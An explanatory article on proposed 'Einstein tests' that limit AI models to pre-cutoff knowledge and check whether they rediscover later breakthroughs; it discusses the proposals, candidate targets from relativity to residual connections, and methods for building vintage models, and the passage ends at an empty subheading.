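# Testing whether AI models limited to past knowledge can rediscover later scientific breakthroughs

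## What is a knowledge-cutoff test of discovery, and who proposed it?

A knowledge-cutoff test of discovery limits an AI model to what people knew before a certain date, gives it the problems of that time, and checks whether it reaches an idea that people reached later. The usual example is either Albert Einstein's special relativity (1905), which changed the physics of space and time, or his general relativity (1915), which explained gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Several researchers proposed versions of the test between 2024 and 2026, mostly to find out whether AI could originate a scientific theory, as opposed to applying existing ones.

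The cutoff matters because current models have already been trained on explanations of later discoveries. Any large chatbot can explain why a moving clock runs slow, including the algebra. This is no evidence that it could have discovered relativity, since its training text contained a vast number of textbooks, lectures and forum posts on the subject.

A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much a model's answers can depend on recognising the theories involved. The researchers showed a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time when every identifier was renamed, about the same as guessing (50%). It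 still got relativity right every time after the renaming, because the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols around it are called.

The percentages are rough because the test used one fairly small model on five cases, with twelve repeats of each. The researchers invented two of the five cases, and accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25%. The model can't have remembered invented episodes, so part of the drop presumably comes from losing meaningful names rather than from losing a memory. The relativity result is still awkward, because relativity is the most popular target for a discovery test and renaming failed to hide it.

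### Training and cutoffs

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers cut text into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training thus lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over a huge collection of text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model can learn physics from this process without separate instruction. For example, a model that has become good at finishing the sentence "nothing can travel faster than" has learned a piece of relativity. Post-training comes later and uses much less text. Developers train the model further on sample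 answers and on problems whose solutions they can score, until it follows instructions, holds a conversation and reasons through a problem at length.

An AI model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing should be in its training data. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described today's systems at a summit in New Delhi as trained and then "kind of frozen", as Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. Researchers often use the cutoff as a rough dividing line between what a model has and hasn't seen. *InquiTree* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on problems drawn from scientific papers, counts a paper as unseen if it came out after the model's documented cutoff, and describes this criterion as approximate. The cutoff applies only to what a model learned in training, so a model with access to a search engine can still find later information.

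Developers can also put the cutoff far in the past by training a new model only on old text. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, calls these models vintage language models. One of them is TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). The model's developers checked the cutoff by measuring how badly it predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, in bits per byte (higher means worse predictions). For TypewriterLM and similar models, the score starts to climb around the cutoff date and is higher overall for events after it. This is roughly what one would hope to see, although the change is gradual.

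### The proposals from 2024 to early 2026

Xiaoxin Yin made the first of the recent proposals in May 2024, in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its written answers from a person's. Yin wanted an equivalent for science, a "qualification test" that an AI agent would have to pass without human help. Yin began by doubting next-token prediction, on the grounds that a model that learns to write code by reading code, or novels by reading novels, has no means of discovering what nobody has taught it.

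Yin proposed seven rediscoveries:

- Kepler's laws and the sun-centred arrangement of the planets, from the positions of objects in the night sky
- the law of inertia and the acceleration of falling bodies, from experiments inside the video game Minecraft
- the equation of a vibrating string, $\partial^2 u/\partial t^2 = c^2\,\partial^2 u/\partial x^2$, from simulated strings
- Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, from a simulator
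- a method for solving differential equations step by step, at least as accurate as the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method
- Huffman coding, a way to compress text by giving common characters shorter codes
- a sorting algorithm whose expected running time grows as $n \log n$

Each target had to be the key to an important discovery, reachable without interacting with the physical world, and reachable from a bounded set of data or tools. The last two conditions rule out most of chemistry, biology and geology. The scheme has no cutoff date because Yin bars the agent from training on human knowledge from any period. Yin justifies testing old discoveries, when the goal is new ones, by a comparison with the board game Go. Making an important new discovery is like beating the world's best player, while passing these tests is like beating an amateur or a top player from a thousand years ago. An agent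 that passed most of the tests would show that its builders were heading in the right direction, and Yin expects it to develop into one that makes important discoveries "in the foreseeable future". Elsewhere, Yin makes the stronger claim that an agent that finishes the test without human help already qualifies as a scientist and can do research on its own.

The name "Einstein test" dates from January 2025, when David Benrimoh, Nace Mikus and Ariel Rosenfeld posted *The Einstein Test*. Their version includes a knowledge cutoff. They present it in the subtitle as a practical test of superintelligence, and conclude that a machine able to reproduce history's celebrated insights would "by definition" at least match the creativity of some of the greatest human minds. This follows only if the machine did the same work as those people. A machine given a well-chosen problem and a tidy file of the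 relevant evidence has had part of that work done for it.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, criticized exam-style tests of AI in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*. The essay responds to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of science into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, but turned out to be a mediocre researcher during a PhD, unable to invent much that wasn't already in a book. Wolf thinks AI benchmarks made of hard questions with known answers reward the same talent for exams. By contrast, Wolf writes, Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun in spite of "all his training dataset".

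In a postscript to the essay, Wolf suggests a better benchmark, in which testers take a recent discovery that the model shouldn't know about and see whether it starts asking the right questions. This needs no historical archive, because the discovery came after the model's own training cutoff. Wolf concedes that the test is hard to arrange when models train on nearly everything available, and he calls the whole matter an open question.

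Hassabis has made the idea famous, in several versions with different dates. The earliest clear version is in Perrigo's April interview for TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and proposed testing whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. He named no cutoff year. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he suggested giving a modern system a cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could find special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. If it could, he said, "perhaps we're nearing an AGI".

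By early 2026 Hassabis had gone back to general relativity. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he uses a 1910 cutoff, and his verdict on the systems of the time is "clearly no". The most quoted version uses a 1911 cutoff. Its most direct record is IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February (it misprints the year of general relativity as 1950). There he called the experiment "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system" and thought AI was still a few years from passing it. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places the remark at the New Delhi summit that same week and quotes him as adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI", which isn't in the transcript's version of the remark. The rest of the quotation is so close to the transcript that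 the newspaper may have got the venue wrong.

The difference matters because Hassabis elsewhere asks for much more than one success. When Manyika, a Google executive, asked whether a battery of tests or a single spark of brilliance would be enough to identify AGI, Hassabis said he would look for several clear cases of invention before considering a system a candidate, and then test it exhaustively for flaws. He also complained, in all three of these later conversations, that models which solve Olympiad problems still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. The fairest reading is that he would take rediscovering relativity as strong evidence of creativity, which he thinks AGI needs, but would want its other abilities shown separately.

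### The protocol in *Communications of the ACM*

The revised Einstein test is the only one of these cutoff proposals with a full procedure. It appeared in May 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, after two computer scientists, David Harel and Peter Stone, had joined the original three authors. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) dropped superintelligence from the title and ask more narrowly whether AI can generate transformative scientific breakthroughs like relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. They note that Wolf, and Hassabis in Perrigo's profile *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025), had meanwhile suggested similar ideas.

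Their procedure goes like this:

1. The makers of the candidate system submit its architecture, specification and training procedures to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. They assemble a dataset of all the knowledge available up to that discovery and nothing from after it. The system may train on this dataset and go back to it during the test. The testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
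3. The testing team gives the system some initial guidance, pointing it at the unsolved problems that scientists of the period faced.
4. A team of experts acts as its research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment, they supply the data, provided that the experiment had been done or could have been done with the techniques of the day. If not, they tell it so, and it may design another experiment, which they then have to get carried out.
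5. The system runs until it announces that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer, or gives up. The testers verify the answer and compare it with the historical discovery. To pass, it must be "formally equivalent to, or superseding", that discovery.

The order of the first two steps is sensible because the makers hand over their design before anyone has picked the target, so they can't tailor it to relativity. But each new target then needs its own dataset and probably its own training from scratch, which is expensive for a large model. The fourth step is the most original part of the scheme. Most discussions of cutoff tests imagine a model working only from existing texts, whereas a real physicist of 1904 could ask a colleague to measure something.

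On the third step, Benrimoh and colleagues warn against a "guiding hand", a prompt that picks out the clues that turned out to matter. But in their own example, they have the system explain time dilation, which is itself a consequence of relativity.

They present the outcome as clear and falsifiable, since the system either reproduces the breakthrough or doesn't, but they deliberately leave out most of the details that would make it so. They set no limits on time or computing resources. They don't specify how to select the experts and breakthroughs, how to curate the data, how to decide in detail whether an answer matches, or how many and what kind of challenges a system must pass. They leave all this to historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in the relevant fields, and add that keeping later information out of the dataset would be a significant challenge.

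The matching rule looks like the largest of these gaps. "Formally equivalent" suggests mathematical equivalence, but two theories can share the same equations and disagree about what those equations describe. The standard example is Lorentz's aether theory and Einstein's special relativity. A system that produced Lorentz's theory would have the right formulas but would arguably have missed the discovery.

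The same article proposes a follow-up, a prospective Einstein test, in which a system receives everything known today and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. The article predicts that this test will need far more time and resources. It suggests that success on the historical test "could signal" success on the prospective one, citing the maxim that the past is the best predictor of the future.

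### Deriving, proposing and choosing

The question of whether a model can rediscover relativity mixes together at least three abilities: deriving a result once someone has posed the problem, proposing the new principle that the result depends on, and choosing the problem.

Special relativity shows how far apart they are. Some of the derivation is easy. Imagine a clock in which a pulse of light bounces between two mirrors a distance $L$ apart. When the clock is at rest, a round trip takes $t_0 = 2L/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Now let the clock move sideways at speed $v$. The light follows a longer, slanted path, and if it still travels at $c$, Pythagoras gives

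$$\left(\frac{ct}{2}\right)^2 = L^2 + \left(\frac{vt}{2}\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{t_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

The moving clock ticks more slowly. A good school pupil can work this out. The hard part is the condition "if it still travels at $c$". Einstein proposed that the speed of light doesn't depend on how the observer is moving, which contradicts common sense. Before that, he had to choose to work on the behaviour of light and moving bodies, when physics had plenty of other puzzles.

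Hassabis ranks coming up with good conjectures above solving them. In the TIME interview he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but he said the point was whether it could come up with conjectures as interesting as those. His fullest account of what that would take is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025. He said there that picking the right question is the hardest part of science. In his account, a good hypothesis splits the possibilities roughly in two, so that either answer is informative, and it has to be testable with the technology available. He doubted that a simple search run on top of a model would be enough to produce one.

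Wolf makes the same distinction using Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion, and in the second game it played a move, move 37, that no human expert would have expected. Wolf still considers this a straight-A student's answer, because the rules of Go had set the question. The equivalent of an Einstein would be to invent Go. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that in science this means asking truly original questions. Hassabis uses the same comparison in The Singju Post's transcript.

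Under this division, the proposals test different things. Yin's agent receives only a simulator of vibrating strings, so its problem is already chosen, though it would have to invent the concept of a derivative itself. In step three of the protocol by Benrimoh and colleagues, the system is given the problem and must find the principle and the derivation itself. Only Wolf's proposal focuses on asking questions, and it is the least developed.

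Hassabis's test is the hardest to place because he has never said, in any of these versions, what the model with the 1911 cutoff would be told. By 1911, Einstein had spent several years trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Asking the model for a theory that does this would give away the choice of problem. If the prompt asked only what was wrong with physics, the model would have to choose the problem itself, and it could fail by raising a good question about something else.

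## Which breakthroughs make good targets?

The choice of target decides much of what a knowledge-cutoff test measures, and so does the exact date of the cutoff. A good target breakthrough, meaning the later discovery that testers ask the model to reach, would meet five conditions:

- The ingredients of the idea existed before the cutoff.
- The idea didn't depend on an experiment that nobody had yet performed.
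- Testers can check the answer.
- Enough writing survives from the period, both to train a capable model and to cover the problem itself.
- Nobody had already half stated the idea.

Few famous discoveries meet all five criteria. When more of a discovery's ingredients were in print, somebody was more likely to have started putting them together.

Germ theory shows that a breakthrough can be a poor target when the experiments needed to support it had not yet been done. In London's 1849 cholera outbreak, the physician William Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed foul air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have arrived at a waterborne microbe because nobody had recorded one. This is fair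 for a model trained only on Farr's records, but the text in print by 1850 also included descriptions of microbes going back well over a century. A language model trained on all of it could perhaps have proposed germ theory, but it would have had little reason to prefer microbes to foul air until people like Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch did the laboratory work.

Djajadikerta makes the same argument about breeders' records and the gene, but it seems too strong here. Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units of inheritance in the 1860s by counting pea plants, without ever seeing a gene. He had to breed the peas to get those counts, so the gene might be a better target for the revised Einstein test, in which human assistants supply experimental results on request, than for a test that relies on text alone.

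Natural selection, by contrast, has accessible sources but would be hard to mark. Djajadikerta notes that Charles Darwin took part of the idea from Charles Lyell's geology and part from Thomas Malthus's economics. Both were in print in English. But the theory is argued in prose and has no equation to check, so a marker would have to decide whether a paragraph about competition between animals is close enough. A marker who also required a correct account of inheritance would fail Darwin himself, who later proposed the mistaken theory that every cell sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs.

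### General relativity, cutoff by cutoff

General relativity is much easier to check because it ends in equations and numbers. Its drawback as a target is that Einstein worked on it for eight years and published a good deal along the way, so each year added to the cutoff gives the model another part of the theory.

A model with a cutoff at the end of 1906 would have special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. It would also have Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, which conflicts with special relativity because Newton's force acts instantly at any distance. The model would also have the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann founded in the 1850s and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned into a working calculus by 1901.

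The data contained only two hints. The first was that an object's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to its weight, which Newton's theory assumes without explaining. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, according to *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Zahavy of Google DeepMind. The second was that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Nineteenth-century astronomers had attributed this difference to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy points out that a system built to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

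The missing idea, the equivalence principle, came in Einstein's review article on special relativity, which *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (2012) dates to 4 December 1907. The principle is that a uniform gravitational field has the same physical effects as an acceleration, so somebody in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the ground or speeding up through empty space. Einstein concluded in the same article that clocks run slower where gravity is stronger, as *First echoes of relativity in Argentine astronomy* (2008) describes, and that gravity bends light rays. *Einstein and Hilbert* quotes a letter from Christmas 1907 in which Einstein already hoped to explain Mercury's orbit.

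The 1910 cutoff that Hassabis proposed in his conversation with Manyika comes after Einstein published the equivalence principle, which he later called his happiest thought. The model would not have to discover the principle itself if its training text included the German scientific yearbook in which it appeared.

Hassabis's better-known date, 1911, is ambiguous because Einstein wrote a relevant paper during that year. He had left the problem of gravity alone for some years and went back to it in Prague in the summer of 1911, according to *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013). He then worked out that the speed of light should vary with the gravitational potential $\Phi$ as $c = c_0(1 + \Phi/c^2)$, and that starlight grazing the sun should therefore bend by a measurable angle. Einstein's paper falls within a cutoff of 31 December 1911 but not one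 of 1 January.

The angle he got was half the right one. For light passing a star of mass $M$ at distance $R$ from its centre, the two predictions are

$$\alpha_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{c^2R}, \qquad \alpha_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{c^2R},$$

where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) gives the 1911 value for the sun as 0.85 arcseconds and *First echoes of relativity in Argentine astronomy* gives 0.87, which is closer to what modern measurements of the sun yield. The final value is about 1.7. The missing half comes from the curvature of space, which the equivalence principle alone doesn't supply.

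This is very useful for marking. A model that answers 1.7 and can derive it has probably found curved space. One that answers 0.87 has got no further than Einstein had in 1911, and may have used only Newton's physics, from which Johann Soldner had reached the same figure a century earlier.

Others then joined in. *Genesis of general relativity* (Ni, 2016) lists theories by Max Abraham, Einstein and Gunnar Nordström between 1911 and 1913, all of which described gravity by a single quantity at each point in space. Einstein published one such theory in February 1912, found fault with its equation within weeks, and added a term for the energy of the gravitational field itself. In August he moved to Zurich and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help.

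Their joint paper of 1913, usually called the *Entwurf* ("outline"), replaced the single quantity with the ten components of the metric, which fix the distance between neighbouring points of spacetime:

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu,\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu.$$

Grossmann had identified Riemann's curvature tensor, the right mathematical object for general relativity. But he concluded that equations built from it would not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, so he and Einstein gave it up. As Zahavy explains, their mistake was in their assumptions about weak, static fields, and it took two years to find.

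With a cutoff at the end of 1914, the model would start with the metric, the curvature tensor and a list of requirements for general relativity. It would mostly have to find an error in a published argument. Zahavy doubts that language models can invent such premises but thinks one could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, and a 1914 cutoff comes close to supplying them. The test isn't trivial, because the model would also have read that the correct route fails, and Nordström's rival theory was still respectable. But the task is much closer to deriving a result than to proposing a principle.

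Einstein finished in November 1915 with four papers in four weeks. The third, on 18 November, explained Mercury. For an orbit with average distance $a$ and eccentricity $e$ (how far it departs from a circle), his theory predicts an extra advance on each orbit of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}.$$

For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it makes in a century. The fourth paper, on 25 November, contained the finished field equations, $R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}g_{\mu\nu}R = -\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$, where the left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side describes matter and energy. Testers could check a model's answer against the equations and against the numbers for Mercury's orbit and the bending of light. The bending of light is the better check, because Mercury's 43 arcseconds were in the astronomical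 literature well before 1906 and a model could adjust a theory until it produced them.

The mathematician David Hilbert presented essentially the same equations in Göttingen on 20 November, five days before Einstein. For decades many physicists gave Hilbert priority. In 1997 three historians reported printer's proofs of his paper, stamped 6 December. Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, notes that the proofs lack the explicit field equations and concludes that Einstein can't have taken his last step from Hilbert's paper. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) adds that Hilbert denied in the proofs that his theory could hold in every coordinate system, as Einstein's does, and that he rewrote them after Einstein's paper came out on 2 December.

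*Einstein, Hilbert and Equations of Gravitation* disputes this and defends Hilbert's originality, citing in part a letter in which Einstein acknowledged receiving Hilbert's equations and called them essentially the same as his own.

Where Hilbert started matters more for choosing a cutoff than the priority dispute does. He had Einstein's published theory to build on, and the two men were writing to each other throughout that month. His work is therefore good evidence that the last step was within reach in 1915, but hardly any evidence that someone could have got there from the physics of 1906. If the aim is to test whether a model can propose the principle behind the theory, the end of 1906 is the best of these dates. A series of models with successive yearly cutoffs would be better still, because testers could see how much of Einstein's work a model needs before it can reach the theory.

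### Special relativity and what was already in print

Special relativity has a drawback as a target because other people had already partly stated it. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published the transformations that keep James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism in the same form for a moving observer. But he still believed in the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and treated the moving observer's "local time" as different from true time.

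On 24 September 1904, Henri Poincaré gave a lecture in Saint Louis on the state of mathematical physics. *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (Giacomini, 2026) traces its contents and circulation. Alongside the conservation of energy, Poincaré listed the principle of relativity, under which the laws of physics are the same for an observer at rest and for one in steady motion. He described how moving observers would set their clocks by light signals, and suggested that physics might need a new mechanics in which nothing could go faster than light. Einstein still had to discard the aether, treat local time as simply time, and derive everything from two postulates.

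The lecture came out in a Paris review on 15 November 1904, in a French mathematical journal in December, and in English in the American journal *The Monist* in January 1905. A model trained only on English text would therefore not have seen it if the text ended in December 1904, but would have if the text ended a month later. Poincaré's book *La valeur de la science*, which included the lecture, was on sale in French-speaking Switzerland by May 1905. Einstein, then living in Bern, submitted his paper at the end of June.

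Giacomini doesn't claim that Einstein read the lecture, and cites the historian Richard Staley, who thinks Einstein didn't know it. Einstein's reading circle in Bern had certainly read an earlier book of Poincaré's, but there is little evidence beyond that. Giacomini (2026) points out in *Conrad Habicht's 1914 Manuscript on Special Relativity* that neither Michele Besso, the friend whom Einstein thanked in his 1905 paper, nor Einstein's wife, Mileva Marić, left a written account of their conversations with him. Hassabis once spoke of giving an AI the information that Einstein had, but nobody can say exactly what that was in 1905, so testers would have to use what was in print.

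The 1901 cutoff that Hassabis has suggested for special relativity looks sensible on this evidence. It excludes Lorentz's 1904 paper and Poincaré's lecture, but keeps the failed attempts to detect the earth's motion through the aether and Lorentz's earlier efforts to explain those failures.

It might even be later than necessary. de Lange and Raab (2026), in *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*, take up a remark by the physicist F. A. Lindemann that scientists could have reached relativity by pure logic soon after Newton. They start from the ordinary rule for converting positions between two observers moving at relative speed $v$, which is $x' = x - vt$. The ordinary rule assumes that both observers agree on lengths. Drop that assumption, insist that the rule look the same from both sides, and the most general version is

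$$x' = \gamma(x - vt), \qquad x = \gamma(x' + vt').$$

Solving these for $t'$ gives

$$t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{V^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/V^2}}.$$

Here $V$ is an unknown speed, and a further argument about combining velocities shows that it must be the same for all observers. An infinite $V$ gives Newton's physics. To find the value of $V$, de Lange and Raab use Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in flowing water. For water with refractive index $n$ flowing at speed $v$, Fizeau's result fits $c/n + v(1 - 1/n^2)$, where $c$ is the speed of light in a vacuum. The new rule for adding velocities gives approximately $c/n + v(1 - c^2/n^2V^2)$, so $V$ must equal $c$ for the two to match.

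An eighteenth-century mathematician could have done the algebra, but de Lange and Raab already knew what result they were looking for. The first person to derive the transformations from the relativity principle alone did so in 1910, five years after Einstein. De Lange and Raab suggest that somebody might have been led to the derivation earlier by trying to prove that lengths are absolute, assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction, as Girolamo Saccheri had tried to do with Euclid's geometry in 1733. Nobody is known to have tried this. If they are right, the ingredients of special relativity existed for about half a century before anyone used them, so we can infer very little about how hard a discovery is from the fact that its ingredients were available.

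### Planck's quantum

Max Planck's quantum of energy (1900) has a much narrower window. Physicists wanted a formula for how the energy radiated by a hot body is spread over different frequencies. The best one available, from 1896, worked at high frequencies, but by early 1900 experimenters in Berlin were reporting that it failed at low ones. More decisive measurements followed in October. That same month Planck presented a formula that fitted all the data:

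$$u(\nu, T) = \frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\,\frac{1}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1},$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency, $T$ the temperature, $k$ Boltzmann's constant and $h$ a new constant. In December he derived it by dividing energy into portions of size $h\nu$.

A cutoff at the end of 1899 excludes most of the evidence, but one at the end of October 1900 includes Planck's formula. If testers used the earlier cutoff and supplied the measurements as a table, a program could find the formula by fitting a curve, roughly as Planck did. AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation behind a set of data, recovered all 100 equations on a benchmark taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, as Djajadikerta reports. In a fair test, the model would have to explain the reason behind the formula. Even that would be hard to mark, because historians disagree about whether Planck in 1900 thought that energy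 really came in portions or was using them as a device for counting.

### Deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, offers targets from the last fifteen years. None of the proposals described so far includes one. Wolf comes closest by suggesting a recent discovery that the model shouldn't know about, "a modern equivalent of special relativity".

Deep learning breakthroughs have large practical advantages as targets. The research is already digital, so nobody has to scan old books, and most papers carry an exact date. A model can also run many of the experiments itself, because they need only a computer. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in a problem for today's AI: a vast space of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Neural network design has all three, while the problem of gravity in 1911 had none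 in any obvious form, so rediscovering a breakthrough in deep learning would be easier than rediscovering one in physics.

The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition is a natural candidate, but not an ideal one. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest and got about 15% of the images wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Their type of network dated from the 1980s, and other groups had already trained such networks on graphics cards. Much of the advance came from combining existing methods at a larger scale, with 1.2 million labelled images and two graphics cards running for most of a week. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2011 could easily suggest training a bigger network on more images, but the surprise was how well this worked, which only the experiment could show.

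Residual connections (2015) make a better target. Researchers had found that adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse, even on the images it was training on. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle just copy their input and do no harm. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft changed each block of layers so that it computes

$$y = x + F(x),$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is what its layers learn. Copying is now easy, since the block only has to make $F$ zero, and networks of over a hundred layers became trainable. The problem and the cure both show up in small networks on small images, so a model could notice the one, try the other and see the improvement for itself at modest cost. The cutoff needs some care. Another group had published highway networks, which use a more complicated form of the same shortcut, in May 2015. The end of 2014 would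 be safer.

The transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, is harder to use as a target. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network weigh every word of a text when processing any one of them. Researchers had been adding attention to translation systems since 2014, and a team at Google then kept the attention and removed most of the rest of the system. Much of the answer was therefore already in print by the end of 2016, and a model with that cutoff could have read it. The paper was publishable because it improved translation, a result that takes little computing power to reproduce today. The transformer became famous later, when companies trained far larger versions on far more text, and a model working with 2016 equipment couldn't have observed those results.

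All three also raise a question about equipment that relativity doesn't. Current programming libraries include residual and transformer blocks as ready-made parts, so a model that runs its own experiments would need old software as well as old text. Testers would also have to decide whether to limit it to the graphics cards of the period. With modern ones, it could try thousands of designs that nobody in 2014 could have afforded to test, and might find the answer by trial and error.

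### Turing's machine and two patents

The results in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers can be derived without a laboratory. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests the paper as a possible target for talkie, along with Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent (1935) and Chester Carlson's patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier (1942). Talkie is a vintage language model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, mostly in English.

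Turing was answering Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. He defined an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, argued that it could carry out any mechanical procedure, and proved that no such machine could decide this for every statement. Testers could have a computer check a model's version of the proof line by line, but they would still have to judge the definition of the machine, which is the more famous part of the work. Alonzo Church reached the same negative answer that year by a method that didn't involve a machine.

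Talkie's cutoff makes this target harder than it looks. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorem in 1931. His proof used numbers to stand for logical statements, and Turing relied on the same kind of coding. The standard statement of Hilbert's question appeared in a 1928 German textbook. A model with talkie's data would probably need the question stated explicitly, and would then have to do part of Gödel's work before starting on Turing's.

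Unlike scientific papers, patents have been checked by an examiner who searched for earlier versions of the idea and decided that it was new, which is some evidence that nobody had stated it fully before. The helicopter is still a weak choice, because inventors had been getting helicopters off the ground since before the First World War, and Sikorsky's arrangement of rotors had to be tested in flight. Xerography is more promising. It mainly combined materials that conduct electricity when light falls on them with powder that clings to a static charge. Both were well known before 1931, and a marker can easily tell whether a model has combined them in the right way. The cutoff should be based on the date of the invention rather than the date of the patent, because Carlson made his first copy in 1938, four years before the patent appeared.

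Of all these targets, general relativity with a 1906 cutoff asks for the most invention. Residual connections would be the easiest to test properly.

| Target | Suggested cutoff | Already in print | New experiment needed? | What testers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity (1915) | End of 1906 | Special relativity, curved geometry, Mercury's anomaly | No | Field equations; 1.7 arcseconds for light near the sun | Almost no data pointed towards it |
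| Special relativity (1905) | 1901 | Failed searches for the aether, Lorentz's early theory | No | Transformations and the status of time | Lorentz's theory shares the formulas |
| Planck's quantum (1900) | End of 1899, with later data supplied | The older radiation formula | Yes, measurements from 1900 | Radiation formula and the reason for it | Curve fitting can find the formula |
| Turing's machine (1936) | End of 1931 | Hilbert's question, Gödel's theorem | No | The proof, by computer | A model could reach the same answer without the machine, as Church did |
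| Xerography (patent 1942) | End of 1930 | Light-sensitive conductors, static charge | Only to show that it works | The steps of the process | The patent appeared years after the invention |
| Residual connections (2015) | End of 2014 | Deep networks, related shortcuts | Yes, but the model can run it | Accuracy of a trained network | Modern hardware could replace insight with search |

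## How is a model built from text before a given date?

After choosing a breakthrough and a cutoff date, testers need a model trained on nothing written later. The strictest method is to take an untrained network and pretrain it only on text from before the cutoff. The resulting model has no later knowledge to remove, provided the text is as old as it appears. *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a talk by Evans, suggests using such models to test scientific invention. For example, testers might check whether a model with a 1989 cutoff can reinvent the web, or whether one with a 1600 cutoff can discover Newton's laws.

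Training from scratch is expensive, but there are two shortcuts. One, described by Evans, is to label every document with its date, train a single model on all of them, and then ask it to answer as of a given year. Evans concedes that later knowledge could still contaminate the answers. The other is to train a finished model further on old text, in the hope of overwriting what it learned earlier.

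Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) tested the second shortcut in *Time Machine GPT*. They trained twelve small models from scratch, with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2011 to 2022, then trained copies of the 2022 model on another billion tokens of each year's data. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Among models dated two years before a leader took office, the retrained copies assigned the name a higher probability than the models trained from scratch did. Copies retrained on data from years before the pandemic also assigned too high a probability to "COVID-19". A billion tokens is less than half of what the 2022 model was originally trained on, so more retraining on old text might have erased more of the later knowledge, but testers would have no easy way to tell when all of it was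 gone.

### From paper to tokens

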